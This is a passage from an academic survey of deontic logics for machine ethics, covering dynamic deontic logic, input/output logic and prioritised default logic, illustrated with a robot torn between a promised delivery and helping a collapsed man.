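Meyer and others mainly wanted to specify information systems. *The Role of Deontic Logic in the Specification of Information Systems* (Meyer, Wieringa and Dignum, 1998) gives the example of a library whose borrowers must return books within three weeks. The library can't force them to, so its system must be able to record that a book is late and work out the consequences, such as a $2 fine. The paper recommends using whatever logic works in a given setting, without "pretensions or claims about a logic of norms, ethics or morality in general".

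### Sequences, choices and not doing something

The logic builds complex actions from simple ones. α ; β means doing α and then β, α ∪ β means doing one or the other, and α & β means doing both at once. Among its theorems are these:

- F(α ; β) ↔ [α]Fβ. A sequence is forbidden if and only if, after its first part, the second part is forbidden.
- F(α ∪ β) ↔ (Fα ∧ Fβ). A choice is forbidden if and only if both options are.
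- Fα → F(α & β). If an action is forbidden, it is still forbidden when combined with another.
- O(α ; β) ↔ (Oα ∧ [α]Oβ). If the robot ought to fetch the medicine and then deliver it, it ought to fetch it, and once it has done so, it ought to deliver it.

The hardest part is defining −α. Meyer rejected the obvious definition, that −α links a state to every state that α does not lead to, partly because two different actions can have the same effect. Suppose the robot could either carry Ben to the doctor or push him there in a wheelchair, and the final state would be identical. Under the obvious definition, pushing Ben would not count as a way of not carrying him.

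Meyer's solution treats a course of action as a series of steps, each of which is a set of basic actions performed together. "Carry Ben" covers every course of action whose first step includes carrying Ben, whatever else happens then or later, and "not carry Ben" covers every course whose first step does not include it. Not doing a sequence α ; β means either not doing α, or doing α and then not doing β. The theorem about obligatory sequences depends on this definition, which makes [−(α ; β)]V equivalent to [−α]V ∧ [α][−β]V, or Oα ∧ [α]Oβ.

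Because "a" leaves open what comes next, it already covers "a, then b". So a and a ∪ (a ; b) describe the same courses of action. If we may replace one with the other inside a formula, then Fa implies F(a ; b) for every b. Albert Anglberger made this replacement in *Dynamic deontic logic and its paradoxes* and showed that if we also add a version of axiom D, Oα → Pα, no possible action is forbidden.

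To see why, suppose that a is forbidden. Then "a, then b" and "a, then −b" are forbidden too, so after a, both b and −b are forbidden. But if −b is forbidden, b is obligatory. So b would be both obligatory and forbidden after a, which D rules out. Therefore a can't lead to any state, so it is impossible.

Meyer replies that the original logic never allowed the replacement. Its semantics also tracks the moment at which an action's effects count, and whether a violation that holds after a still holds after b depends on b. As a result, even the familiar law that [α ∪ β]p is equivalent to [α]p ∧ [β]p now holds only with restrictions, and many later versions of the logic allow negation only of basic actions.

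Meyer's logic also leaves out D, so unlike standard deontic logic and Murakami's axioms, it allows conflicts of duty. If carrying on and stopping both lead to a violation, each is both forbidden and obligatory, and the logic remains consistent.

### Killing the president and opening the door

Another difficulty is that the definitions depend only on the state in which an action ends. The computer scientist Ron van der Meyden objected that this can make a terrible act permissible if something harmless follows it. According to one of Meyer's theorems,

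⟨α⟩Pβ → P(α ; β).

As Meyer retells the objection, if opening the door is permitted once the president has been killed, then killing the president and opening the door is permitted. Meyer sums up the problem as the end justifying the means.

This inference works because V can become false again, which lets later actions wipe out earlier wrongs. Making V permanent, so that it means "a violation has occurred at some time", would block the inference, because killing the president and then opening the door would end in a violation and so be forbidden. But everything else the killer did from then on would also be forbidden, including calling a doctor or confessing, so the logic would no longer distinguish good actions from bad ones after the first violation.

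Meyer and colleagues developed two remedies. One is to use a separate violation constant for each norm (V₁, V₂ and so on). After the killer confesses, the constant for killing is then still true, but the one for concealing a crime is false. The other remedy is to compare the states before and after the action. An action that introduces a violation is deontically undesirable, one that removes a violation is desirable, and one that does neither is indifferent.

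Van der Meyden (1990), in *The Dynamic Logic of Permission*, changed the semantics instead. In this logic, each step from one state to another is either permitted ("green") or not, and a course of action is green only if all its steps are. Killing the president is not a green step, so no course of action that begins with it is green. Sergot and Craven later classified both steps and states as green or red, and required that a green step from a green state always lead to a green state. A red step may also lead to a green state, so in their system an action can be wrong even when its result is not.

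### Is it a deontological logic?

Dynamic deontic logic is arguably deontological because its prohibitions are about kinds of action and allow no exceptions. If lying is forbidden in some state, then by the theorem Fα → F(α & β), lying while doing something else is forbidden there too, even if the other action saves a life. This resembles Kant's view of perfect duties.

But the theorem is less strict than it sounds. "Lying is forbidden" means that every way of lying leads to a violation, even a lie that saves a life. If the designer thinks a life-saving lie violates nothing, then lying as such is not forbidden in a state where such a lie is possible, and only lying without saving a life may be. The prohibition also applies only in the state where we evaluate it, so lying can be forbidden in one situation and permitted in the next. Even a particularist could accept the theorem if the designer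 chose V separately for each situation.

The status of an action depends entirely on the status of the states it leads to. Meyer and colleagues show this with an example from overseas trade, in which a seller hands goods to a carrier and receives a bill of lading, a document that proves ownership. They begin with a rule about states: it ought to be the case that if the carrier has the goods, the seller has the bill. In Anderson's style, any state in which the carrier has the goods and the seller doesn't have the bill is a violation. If the seller doesn't have the bill yet, handing over the goods without receiving it leads to such a state. This action is therefore forbidden, even though there is no rule about handing over goods.

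Other logics do without V. They interpret permission and prohibition independently of the operators that describe an action's effects, as *Automated Reasoning over Deontic Action Logics with Finite Vocabularies* (2014) explains. *Deontic Action Logics* (2025) sets out the logician Krister Segerberg's version, in which P(α) and F(α) are basic formulas and the language cannot describe what holds after an action. A prohibition therefore applies to the action itself rather than to its results. A utilitarian could still calculate which kinds of action usually do harm and mark those as forbidden.

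### The robot under four meanings of V

In Meyer's logic, V can stand for anything a designer wants to avoid. We again assume that the robot can either continue to Ana or help Ben, so not helping means continuing. We can treat the passer-by's call as something that may or may not happen in the same step.

Let V first mean "the robot left Ben". If the robot continues, V is true whether or not the passer-by calls, so continuing is forbidden and helping is therefore obligatory. This duty holds even if an ambulance is certain to come, and it doesn't depend on the values in the designer's table.

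Now let V mean "Ben got no help". If the robot continues and the passer-by calls, Ben gets help, so one way of continuing avoids the violation V. Continuing is therefore permitted. Helping is also permitted, but it isn't obligatory.

| V means | Continuing to Ana | Helping Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The robot left Ben | Forbidden | Obligatory |
| Ben got no help | Permitted | Permitted |
| The robot broke its promise to Ana | Obligatory | Forbidden |
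| The robot could have brought about a better outcome | Permitted | Permitted |

The last row is an act utilitarian's version of V. With the values from the table, continuing is the worse act if nobody calls, and helping is the worse act if somebody does. Neither is certain to be worse, so neither is forbidden. The logic is the same in all four rows, which is strong evidence that it has no deontological ethics built in.

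A follower of Ross might use two constants, one for the broken promise and one for leaving Ben. Helping is then forbidden with respect to the promise and obligatory with respect to Ben. Both duties can be expressed without contradiction, which fits Ross's view that both are real considerations, but the logic provides no way to determine which is more pressing.

### All or nothing about risk

F forbids an action when every way of doing it leads to a violation. So when V means "Ben got no help", the robot may continue if there is any chance, even one in a million, that a passer-by will call an ambulance. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) uses a different logic, with separate violations for each norm, but it too forbids an agent to do something if it will lead to a violation "in all next steps".

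A stricter notion, strong permission (Pₛα), means that no way of doing α leads to a violation ([α]¬V). It was meant to solve a separate problem with sentences like "you may post the letter or burn it", which in ordinary speech leave the choice to you. In Meyer's logic, Pα implies P(α ∪ β), so permission to post the letter implies permission to post it or burn it, even if burning it is forbidden. With strong permission, a choice is permitted only if both options are. Van der Meyden argues that legal information systems need both permission as free choice and permission as the absence of a prohibition.

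Strong permission is very cautious. When V means "Ben got no help", continuing to Ana is not strongly permitted, because the passer-by may not call. Helping is strongly permitted if the robot's help is certain to reach Ben. Bringsjord and colleagues proposed that a robot should do only what it can prove permissible. Such a robot could continue or help under Meyer's original permission, but could only help under strong permission. The definition of permission therefore changes what the robot may do even when the facts and the meaning of V stay the same, which supports the practical fixing claim.

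But if there were even a tiny chance that the robot's help would fail, neither action would be strongly permitted, and the robot would have nothing it may do. Strong permission also implies that if you may fire a gun, you may fire it while aiming at the president, since that is one way of firing a gun. Meyer and colleagues therefore limited strong permission to a context, a list of the actions to consider, which leaves out aiming at the president. Someone has to write that list, and it is part of the moral content.

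A designer can also build risk into V. If V means "the robot left Ben with less than a 90% chance of getting help", then continuing is forbidden on most streets. The logic can handle this definition, but the designer chooses the 90% threshold.

### Ranking actions by expected value

A recent logic replaces the violation constant with numbers. Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, presents Deontic Action Model Logic, which builds on a logic of how actions change what agents know. Its ought works as follows:

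1. Each possible world has a number for how desirable it is. All agents share these numbers.
2. Each action open to the agent leaves only some worlds possible.
3. The expected deontic value of an action is the average value of the worlds that the agent considers possible after it. All of these worlds count as equally likely.
4. The agent ought to do α, on the assumption that p, if p holds after α and no other available action has a higher expected value.

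Cignarale applies this to a well-known puzzle. Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or shaft B, and nobody knows which. Floodwater is coming, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If they block the miners' shaft, all ten survive; if they block the other, all ten die; if they block neither, one dies. On average, five miners survive if the rescuers block A or B, and nine survive if they block neither, so they ought to block neither.

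If V meant "the rescuers could have saved more people", Meyer's definitions would forbid blocking neither shaft, because that always saves one fewer person than blocking the right shaft and so always leads to a violation. They would permit blocking A, because the miners might be there. The other logic, with the same numbers of survivors, requires blocking neither shaft, which is the only sensible action.

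The robot's average is 5 if it continues and 7 if it helps Ben, so in Cignarale's logic it ought to help. The belief-based ought in stit logic gives the same result for a probability of one half. Cignarale leaves explicit probabilities to future work, but a designer could imitate them by adding worlds. With nine worlds in which the passer-by calls and one in which the passer-by doesn't, continuing averages 9 and helping averages 7.8, so the robot ought to continue.

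If three worlds have a call and one doesn't, continuing and helping tie at 7.5. The robot then ought to continue and also ought to help, though it can't do both. Most people would say it may do either, but the logic has no operator for permission yet. Cignarale regards multiple obligations as an expected feature of deontic logics and does not try to resolve them.

In another example, a nurse or doctor called Alice has to choose between two drugs. One almost always works, but is useless for patients with a certain allergy, and the other works for 40% of patients. Alice doesn't know whether her patient has the allergy. The drugs' expected values are 50 and 40, so she ought to give the first. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient is allergic. If Alice knew this too, she ought to give the second drug, and Cignarale derives from this that Bethany ought to tell her. The derivation needs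 the added condition that Alice should know about the allergy, because before Alice has chosen a drug, telling her and keeping quiet have the same expected value for Bethany.

One axiom in the paper is too strong. It states that an agent ought to do α assuming not-p if and only if α is possible and it is false that the agent ought to do α assuming p. Let p be a contradiction. No action is obligatory on that assumption, so by the axiom every possible action is obligatory, including blocking shaft A. The definition of "ought" doesn't have this consequence, and adding the condition that α has the highest expected value would repair the axiom. But a robot that used a theorem prover with the axioms as printed could prove that it ought to do every action it can perform.

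If the numbers measure how good a world is for everyone, this ought has the same truth condition as in a consequentialist theory that requires agents to maximise expected good. Its obligations are still obligations to perform actions, so an ought that applies to actions is not evidence of a deontological theory.

### Software agents that guard private data

Rules about kinds of action are common in privacy law and professional ethics, which often permit one person to pass on information and forbid another to do so. In *SophoLab* (2007), Wiegel built software agents to follow such rules, starting from deontic epistemic action logic. Jeroen van den Hoven and Gert-Jan Lokhorst had created this logic by combining logics of obligation, knowledge and action. Its action operator is "sees to it that", so it is closer to stit logic than to Meyer's logic.

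In Wiegel's system, unusually, each piece of information is itself a software agent, with the goals of keeping its data correct and controlling who receives them. Each item is labelled with the sphere of life it belongs to, such as medicine or insurance. Anyone who requests it must state what they want it for, and the agent checks this purpose against the label. Patients may tell anyone about their health but may not change their medical records, while their doctors may change the records but may not freely disclose a patient's health information.

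Wiegel took the idea of spheres from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who argued that an advantage in one sphere, such as politics, should not bring an advantage in another, such as trade. So the moral content comes from a theory of justice, and the logic provides a notation for it. Wiegel considers the objection that such agents are too mechanical, since people are sometimes right to withhold information or tell a white lie. Wiegel replies in part that many well-meant lies do harm, so stricter rules may be better on balance. This is an argument from consequences, although the system it defends seems from the outside to follow strict duties.

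Wiegel implemented the system in JACK, a programming environment for agents that have beliefs, goals and plans. JACK had no built-in notion of obligation, so Wiegel had to translate obligations into plans with conditions on when to carry them out. Wiegel concludes, in one of the propositions accompanying the thesis, that combining modal logics works very well for describing how an agent ought to behave but is "of little use" for building an agent that behaves that way.

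## Input/output logic and codes of norms

Input/output logic, which the logicians David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced in 2000, derives a list of obligations from a list of norms and a description of the situation, both supplied by the user. In stit logic and dynamic deontic logic, by contrast, "the robot ought to help Ben" is a formula that is true or false in a model, and the formula does not show which norm the duty comes from. Input/output logic looks more like a rule book than these logics do, so one might expect it to encode a rule-based ethics.

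### Norms as pairs

*What is Input/Output Logic?* (Makinson and van der Torre 2003) begins with the difference between norms and statements. The statement "the door is locked" is true or false, but the norm "lock the door" is neither. People can obey a norm, ignore it or criticise it by appeal to another norm, as when they call a law unjust. Walter Dubislav and Jørgen Jørgensen noticed in the 1930s that the lack of truth values is a problem for a logic of norms. Most deontic logics still apply "and", "or" and "not" to norms as if norms were statements.

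Input/output logic writes a norm as a pair (a, x), which means "if a, then x is obligatory". Both a and x are ordinary sentences, but the pair is not a sentence, so we can't negate it or put it inside a longer formula. We can give the robot two norms:

- (promise, deliver): if it has promised to deliver the medicine, it ought to deliver it.
- (collapsed, help): if someone has collapsed, it ought to help.

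A set N of norms is a code. The claim that x is obligatory under N in a given situation is still true or false, but it is a claim about the code. A historian could use the logic to work out what a duelling code required of an insulted officer without believing that anyone ought to fight duels. Makinson and van der Torre call the logic a "secretarial assistant" to the code. It prepares the information that goes into the code and unpacks what comes out, but does not choose the norms.

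### Four output operations

Let Cn(A) be everything that follows from A in classical logic, and let N(A) be the requirements of all the norms in N whose conditions belong to A. The simplest operation, simple-minded output, has three steps:

1. Work out everything that follows from the facts A. This is Cn(A).
2. Collect the requirement of every norm whose condition is in Cn(A). This is N(Cn(A)).
3. Work out everything that follows from those requirements. This is the output, Cn(N(Cn(A))).

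If the facts are "promise" and "collapsed", the output contains "deliver", "help" and "deliver and help". It doesn't contain "collapsed", because facts do not pass into the output, so we never conclude that Ben ought to have collapsed.

The other three operations add reasoning by cases, the reuse of outputs as inputs, or both. In their definitions, a complete set is either the set of all sentences or a maximally consistent set, which contains, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation but not both.

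| Operation | Definition | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Simple-minded (out₁) | Cn(N(Cn(A))) | |
| Basic (out₂) | Whatever is in Cn(N(V)) for every complete set V that contains A | Reasoning by cases |
| Reusable (out₃) | Cn(N(B)), where B is the smallest set that contains A, N(B) and everything that follows from B | Reuse of outputs as inputs |
| Basic reusable (out₄) | Whatever is in Cn(N(V)) for every complete set V that contains A and N(V) | Both |

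*A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (Steen 2025) gives an example that needs both additions. If I park here, I ought to get a ticket or a fine. If I get a ticket, I ought to pay, and if I get a fine, I ought to pay. The input is that I park here. All four operations yield "ticket or fine", but only out₄ also yields "pay", because deriving it requires reusing "ticket or fine" as an input and then reasoning by cases.

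The choice of operation can change what the robot ought to do. Suppose the designer makes its duties depend on whether the passer-by has called an ambulance:

- (promise ∧ called, deliver)
- (collapsed ∧ ¬called, help)

The robot has no information about whether anyone has called. Under out₁, neither condition follows from the facts, so the robot has no duties and may stand still. Under out₂, it ought to deliver or help, since one of the two conditions must hold. The facts and norms are the same in both cases, so the difference in duties supports the practical fixing claim.

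The robot's duties also depend on whether the logic reuses outputs as inputs. If we add the norm (help, report), the robot must tell the clinic whenever it helps somebody. Under out₁, the robot ought to report only if the facts include that it helps. Under out₃, the duty to help is enough to create the duty to report, so a robot that walked past Ben would still have a duty to report help it never gave.

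### The derivation rules

Makinson and van der Torre also describe the operations by rules that derive new pairs from old ones:

- Strengthening the input: from (a, x) to (b, x), if a follows from b.
- Weakening the output: from (a, x) to (a, y), if y follows from x.
- Conjunction: from (a, x) and (a, y) to (a, x ∧ y).
- Disjunction of inputs: from (a, x) and (b, x) to (a ∨ b, x).
- Cumulative transitivity: from (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y) to (a, y).

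The first three rules give out₁. Adding disjunction of inputs gives out₂, adding cumulative transitivity instead gives out₃, and all five rules together give out₄. In the parking example, disjunction of inputs derives (ticket ∨ fine, pay) from (ticket, pay) and (fine, pay). Strengthening the input then gives (parking ∧ (ticket ∨ fine), pay). Cumulative transitivity combines this with the norm (parking, ticket ∨ fine) to give (parking, pay).

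Weakening the output corresponds to the theorem O(a ∧ b) → Oa, and the consequentialists Nair discusses would object to both for the same reason.

Makinson and van der Torre consider one more rule, which allows any pair (a, a) and so carries the facts over into the output. Adding it to out₂ or out₄ turns the logic into ordinary classical logic, in which the norm (a, x) works like the statement "if a, then x". Steen uses the norm (⊤, ¬k) to show why this is a problem. Here ⊤ is a sentence that is always true and k means "someone kills", so the norm forbids killing in all circumstances. If somebody does kill, the statement "if ⊤, then ¬k" contradicts the facts, and every statement follows. If the norm is kept as a pair, it yields the output ¬k while k is among the facts, which is a violation but not a contradiction.

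### Norms without exceptions

Strengthening the input rules out exceptions to any norm. From (promise, deliver) we can derive (promise ∧ collapsed, deliver). Once the robot has promised, no further fact can cancel the duty. A Kantian perfect duty might work like this, but Ross's duties do not. Adding the norm (collapsed, ¬deliver) wouldn't help, because the two duties would contradict each other and everything would become obligatory.

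Deontic logics still need some form of strengthening of the antecedent, the rule that an obligation in one situation also holds in more specific ones. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (Parent 2026) discusses Horty's example of three rules of etiquette: you ought not to eat with your fingers, you ought to put your napkin on your lap, and if you are served asparagus, you ought to eat it with your fingers. A guest who is served asparagus should use their fingers but still put the napkin on their lap. Unrestricted strengthening implies that the guest both ought and ought not to use their fingers, while without any strengthening the napkin rule no longer applies when asparagus is served. Parent points out that a child who hears "do not eat with your fingers" naturally takes the rule to cover dishes that nobody mentioned, and that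 obligations could not guide action without any strengthening.

A designer could instead write the exceptions into the norm, as in (promise ∧ ¬collapsed, deliver). But the robot would then have a duty to deliver only if its facts established that nobody had collapsed, and the condition would grow with every exception the designer thought of.

### Cutting back the code

Makinson and van der Torre's own solution adapts a technique from the logic of belief change: remove just enough norms to make the output fit the situation. In Steen's version, the user supplies a code N, facts A and a set of constraints C, which the output must not contradict. Constrained output then works as follows:

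1. Find the subsets of N whose output, given A, is consistent with C.
2. Keep the maximal ones, meaning those that would lose this consistency if we put back any norm that is missing.
3. Work out the output of each maximal set.
4. Combine these outputs. The meet contains what all of them yield, and the join contains what at least one of them yields.

Logicians also call the meet "sceptical" and the join "credulous".

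Steen illustrates the procedure with a puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. You ought to help your neighbour. If you help, you ought to say that you are coming, and if you don't help, you ought not to say so. You don't help. Under out₃ the output is contradictory, because out₃ reuses the duty to help as an input, and it clashes with the fact that you don't help. If we make that fact a constraint, we have to drop the first norm. The other two remain, and the output is that you ought not to say you are coming. There is only one maximal set, so the meet and the join are the same.

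In this example, constrained output can give the obligation that applies after a duty has been violated, but it doesn't automatically give exceptions priority over general rules. For the guest with asparagus, one maximal set keeps the general rule about fingers and another keeps the special rule. Both keep the napkin rule, so the meet includes the napkin obligation but leaves open whether the guest should use their fingers.

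### The gentle murderer

The best-known puzzle about contrary-to-duty obligations, such as the duty to erase unlawfully processed data, comes from James Forrester (1984). In his example, one ought not to kill, but if one kills, one ought to kill gently. If somebody does kill, we might conclude in standard deontic logic that the killer ought to kill gently. Killing gently is a way of killing, so the killer ought to kill, which contradicts the first obligation.

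Let g mean "the killing is gentle". The two norms are (⊤, ¬k) and (k, k ∧ g), and the fact is k. Without constraints, the output contains both ¬k and k, and therefore every other formula. With k as a constraint, the prohibition is excluded because its requirement is inconsistent with k. The norm about gentle killing remains, and the output is k ∧ g.

Weakening the output still gives k by itself, so the killer ought to kill. This is odd, but it guides nobody, since the killing is a settled fact. The designer can avoid the oddity by writing the second norm as (k, g), because the output is then just g.

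The prohibition on killing is no longer in the output. Steen regards it as still in force in principle, although the killer can no longer comply with it. But a machine that monitors compliance would still need access to it. Parent cites earlier work on the problem of how a system can record a violation if the violated obligation disappears. If the second norm is (k, g), the system can also compute the unconstrained output, which contains ¬k and g, and detect the violation by comparing this output with the fact k.

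Makinson and van der Torre suggest that cutting back the code may be right when the fact used as a constraint is unalterable, but not when somebody could still change it. If the killer has not yet struck, k should not be a constraint. A robot that predicted it would walk past Ben, and entered this prediction as a constraint, would lose its duty to help him. Its designer therefore has to make a moral as well as a technical decision about whether a robot's own future choices can ever count as settled.

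Parent gives a test for telling contrary-to-duty norms from exceptions. A specific norm overrides a general one if it meets three conditions:

- The two requirements are incompatible.
- The specific norm has the narrower condition.
- Someone in the specific situation could still comply with the general norm.

The asparagus rule passes the test because a guest who is served asparagus could still use a fork. The norm about gentle killing fails the third condition because nobody who kills can also obey the prohibition on killing. The prohibition therefore stays in force.

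### How wording changes duties

Makinson and van der Torre list their doubts about constrained output. The most serious is that the result can depend on how a code is worded. In their example, the rules forbid a cottage to have a fence or a dog, but require a fence and a warning sign wherever there is a dog. The cottage has a dog. If "no fence or dog" is a single norm, the logic drops it, and the owner ought to put up a fence and a sign. If we split it into "no fence" and "no dog", the logic has to drop only "no dog". "No fence" remains in one maximal set and the rule about dogs in the other, so the meet of their outputs no longer requires a fence.

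Moral codes have the same problem. Suppose a code consists of a single norm, "do not kill or steal". Somebody who has already killed can't comply with it, so the norm no longer applies, and the killer has no duty not to steal. If the code lists the two prohibitions separately, the duty not to steal remains. Most people would say the two codes demand the same thing.

One repair is to split every norm into its smallest parts before applying the code. Makinson and van der Torre say this works in the cottage example but wonder whether it suits others, and say that it looks "suspiciously like hacking". A robot's designer would have to be careful about how the norms are divided.

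### The robot's two norms

The robot's code consists of the norms (promise, deliver) and (collapsed, help), and the conditions of both norms hold. The robot cannot do both actions, so the constraint is ¬(deliver ∧ help). Each norm is consistent with the constraint by itself, but the two together are not, so there are two maximal consistent sets, each containing one norm.

One set yields "deliver" and the other yields "help". Their meet is "deliver or help", because that follows from either. Their join contains both "deliver" and "help".

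Under the meet, the robot must not stand still but is otherwise free. The dominance ought in stit logic gave a similar result, but that result depended on the values in the designer's table. The meet doesn't use those values, so the output would be the same even if helping Ben were worth a million or an ambulance were certain to come. The number of norms doesn't matter either. If the robot had made ten promises that it could keep only by leaving Ben, the meet would be "keep all ten or help".

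The join gives the robot two duties that it cannot fulfil together. It doesn't itself contain "deliver and help", since neither output does, but a program that drew further conclusions from the joined list would derive it. The choice between meet and join is partly ethical, because a philosopher who believes in genuine moral dilemmas, where every option is wrong, might still prefer the join as a description of the robot's situation, while someone who thinks that duties never truly conflict will prefer the meet.

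Neither tells the robot which way to go. For that, it would need something more, such as a ranking of its norms.

### Is this a rule-based ethics?

Input/output logic is structured as a code of norms. It assigns no values to outcomes and derives every obligation from a norm that somebody wrote. This suits a rule utilitarian, a Kantian with a list of duties, or a believer in the Ten Commandments.

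But N can be any set of norms. An act utilitarian could use a single norm, (⊤, best), where "best" means that the robot performs the act with the best outcome. The basic operations would then yield "best" but not "help", even if the facts include "if the robot does what is best, it helps Ben", because these operations do not carry facts into the output. The designer can carry the facts over with the extra rule, or write a norm for each act, such as (helping is best, help) and (delivering is best, deliver). A particularist could write a separate norm for every fully described situation. Strengthening the input would then do no harm, because no new facts can be added to a complete description.

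Input/output logic defines what is obligatory under a code. It does not state a rule-based ethical theory either, because an ethical theory has to explain why one code matters and others don't. A rule utilitarian would cite the benefits of the rules and a Kantian would cite a test for maxims, but the logic includes neither explanation.

Parent's work makes the rule-book form look even less significant. Parent's own system ranks worlds as better or worse, as the ranking semantics for standard deontic logic does, but derives the ranking from a code. One world is at least as good as another if every norm violated in the first is also violated in the second. A general norm doesn't count as violated where a more specific one overrides it. A second ranking, by how normal the worlds are, keeps exceptional situations from affecting general duties, so "do not eat with your fingers" stays in force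 in ordinary circumstances even though asparagus is an exception.

Parent shows that the part of this system that deals with obligation can be translated into constrained input/output logic. The same obligations can therefore come from either a ranking of worlds or a list of rules. Calling a world "best" here means only that it breaches the code least.

### Combining the codes of several people

*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) proposes a component that uses codes of norms to make moral recommendations to a machine when people disagree. Everyone with a stake in the machine's behaviour supplies norms in advance. These stakeholders may follow different ethical theories or none. The system can ignore where the norms come from, which the designers see as an advantage of using norms.

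The Jiminy derives duties in much the same way as simple-minded output, but first it applies constitutive norms, which classify facts, such as "being registered in Norway counts as doing business there". Liao and colleagues excluded reasoning by cases because it makes the computation harder. They also excluded the reuse of obligations as inputs because such reuse causes trouble in puzzles such as Chisholm's and Forrester's.

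In their main example, a smart speaker has recorded evidence of a grave threat to society. The law requires the manufacturer to comply with the law in general, and companies that do business in Norway to comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation. The user's norms are to protect privacy and to report grave threats. The manufacturer's norm is to collect data without explicit permission when there is such a threat. The Jiminy turns these norms into arguments, works out which arguments defeat which others, and looks for sets that can stand together. It does this at up to four levels:

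1. It considers each party separately. The law's conclusion is to comply with the law, the manufacturer's is to collect data and the user's is to protect privacy. These conflict.
2. It puts all the arguments together. This leaves two options: collect data and report the threat, or protect privacy.
3. It puts all the norms together, so that one argument can use norms from several parties. The manufacturer's registration in Norway now triggers the law's norm about the GDPR. There are three options instead of two, so the dilemma has become worse.
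4. It applies rules about whose norms take priority. When a device collects data, the law outranks the manufacturer, and when there is a threat, the law outranks the user. The speaker then ought to comply with the law and the GDPR and report the threat.

The third level sometimes succeeds, as in a variant where the law contains a permission not to protect privacy instead of the norm about the GDPR. Permissions defeat obligations in this system, so the duties to protect privacy and to collect data no longer hold, and the speaker ought to comply with the law and report the threat. But in the original example, the answer comes from the priorities that somebody wrote into the Jiminy. If there were no threat, its rules would rank the user above the law.

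The method of comparing arguments also affects the outcome. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) describes an earlier version of the system, in which a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana where it is illegal. The set of arguments for calling the police appeals to legality and health. The opposing set appeals to responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the good of consumers and also health. One ranking of these values puts legality first and health last.

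Comparing the two sets requires extending this ranking from single values to sets. Under the "democratic" principle, a set is at least as good as another if, for each value in the other, it contains one that ranks at least as high. The set with legality wins, and the house calls the police. Under the "elitist" principle, a set is at least as good as another if every value in it ranks at least as high as some value in the other. Both sets contain health, the lowest value, so both meet this condition and they tie. In this clear case of the practical fixing claim, the facts, the norms and the ranking of values stay the same, but whether the house has to call the police depends on a formal principle that few of its owners would think to ask about.

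A possible advantage of such systems is that people can follow their reasoning. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes the Jiminy as a moral advisor for artificial agents and suggests that arguments may make a decision easier to explain because they show what caused it.

### Computing the output

Programs for input/output logic itself are fairly new. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) describes proof systems for input/output logic as still at an early stage of development, and according to Steen, constrained output has no known proof theory. This is a difficulty for the kind of robot Bringsjord and colleagues proposed, which acts only on what it can prove.

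Steen avoids the problem by translating it into questions of satisfiability: is there a way of making the basic sentences true or false so that all the formulas in a given set are true? Computer scientists have developed powerful programs, called SAT solvers, for such questions. Steen's own program, rio, uses them as follows:

- To test whether a norm (a, x) applies, it adds ¬a to the facts. If the result is unsatisfiable, a follows from the facts and the norm applies. Simple-minded output takes one such test for each norm.
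- For reusable output, it adds the new obligations to the input and repeats the tests until no further norm applies.
- For reasoning by cases, it looks for minimal sets of norms such that the facts guarantee at least one of their conditions.
- For constrained output, it starts with the whole code and removes norms one at a time, in every possible way, until the output fits the constraints.

In the worst case, computing constrained output requires checking every subset of the code, and a code with 20 norms has more than a million subsets.

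The result is a finite list of formulas from which all the robot's obligations follow. Steen argues that an agent in a new situation needs such a list. If it could only check whether a particular act is obligatory, it would have to guess which acts to check and might miss an important duty.

Steen tried rio on a dispute between two courts and left a larger evaluation to future work. In 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union on the European Central Bank's bond-buying programme. The German court held that the European court had made a serious error of method and so exceeded its powers. The European court considered its own method sound. Steen encoded the dispute, including both courts' views, in nine norms.

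Without constraints, the output is a contradiction. With the facts as constraints, there are three maximal sets of norms, one for the European court's view and two for the German court's. Joining their outputs also produces a contradiction. The meet of the outputs includes a duty to follow the ruling if its method is sound, but the courts disagree about whether it is sound.

Steen then ranked the norms. Rio concludes that the German court must not follow the ruling if that court's view of the method ranks highest, and that it must if the European court's view does. The user has to supply the ranking, and rio accepts either one.

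## Prioritised default logic and the weighing of reasons

Ranking is built into prioritised default logic, whereas in input/output logic ranking the norms is optional. John Horty, whose dominance ought is the basis of most deontic stit logic, set out prioritised default logic in the book *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). He started from the computer scientist Raymond Reiter's logic for defaults, which are rules with exceptions. For example, "birds fly" is a default. If we know only that Tweety is a bird, we conclude that Tweety flies, but we withdraw the conclusion if we learn that Tweety is a penguin.

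Reasons for action seem to work similarly. In *The Logic of Reasons*, Nair and Horty (2014) imagine that you have arranged to meet Emma for lunch and on the way find your friend Max drowning in a canal. The arrangement is a reason to meet Emma, and it would settle what you ought to do if Max were not drowning. This sounds much like Ross's account of prima facie duties, so if any deontic logic encodes Ross's ethics, it is probably prioritised default logic.

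### Facts, defaults and priorities

A default theory has three parts:

- W, the background facts, is a set of ordinary sentences.
- D is a set of defaults. A default A → B has a premise A and a conclusion B, and we can read it as "A is a reason for B".
- < is a priority ordering. d < d′ means that d′ is stronger than d.

The arrow in a default is weaker than ordinary "if … then", because the premise can be true and the conclusion still not follow. The robot's facts are that it made a promise, that Ben has collapsed, and that it can't do both things: ¬(deliver ∧ help). It has two defaults:

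- d₁: promise → deliver
- d₂: collapsed → help

No default may be stronger than itself, and if d₃ is stronger than d₂ and d₂ is stronger than d₁, then d₃ is stronger than d₁. But the ordering doesn't have to rank every pair of defaults. Nair and Horty defend this with two examples. In the first, which comes from Jean-Paul Sartre, a student in the Second World War felt that he ought to join the Free French and that he ought to stay at home with his mother. These reasons may be too different to compare. In the second, you have accidentally promised each of two identical twins a private dinner on the same evening, so your two reasons are equally strong.

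### Which defaults are binding

A scenario is any set of defaults. The robot has two defaults, so there are four scenarios: neither rule, the promise rule alone, the rescue rule alone, or both. To find the acceptable ones, Horty classifies defaults relative to a scenario S. A default is

- triggered if its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of the defaults in S,
- conflicted if the negation of its conclusion follows from them,
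- defeated if stronger triggered defaults count against it, and
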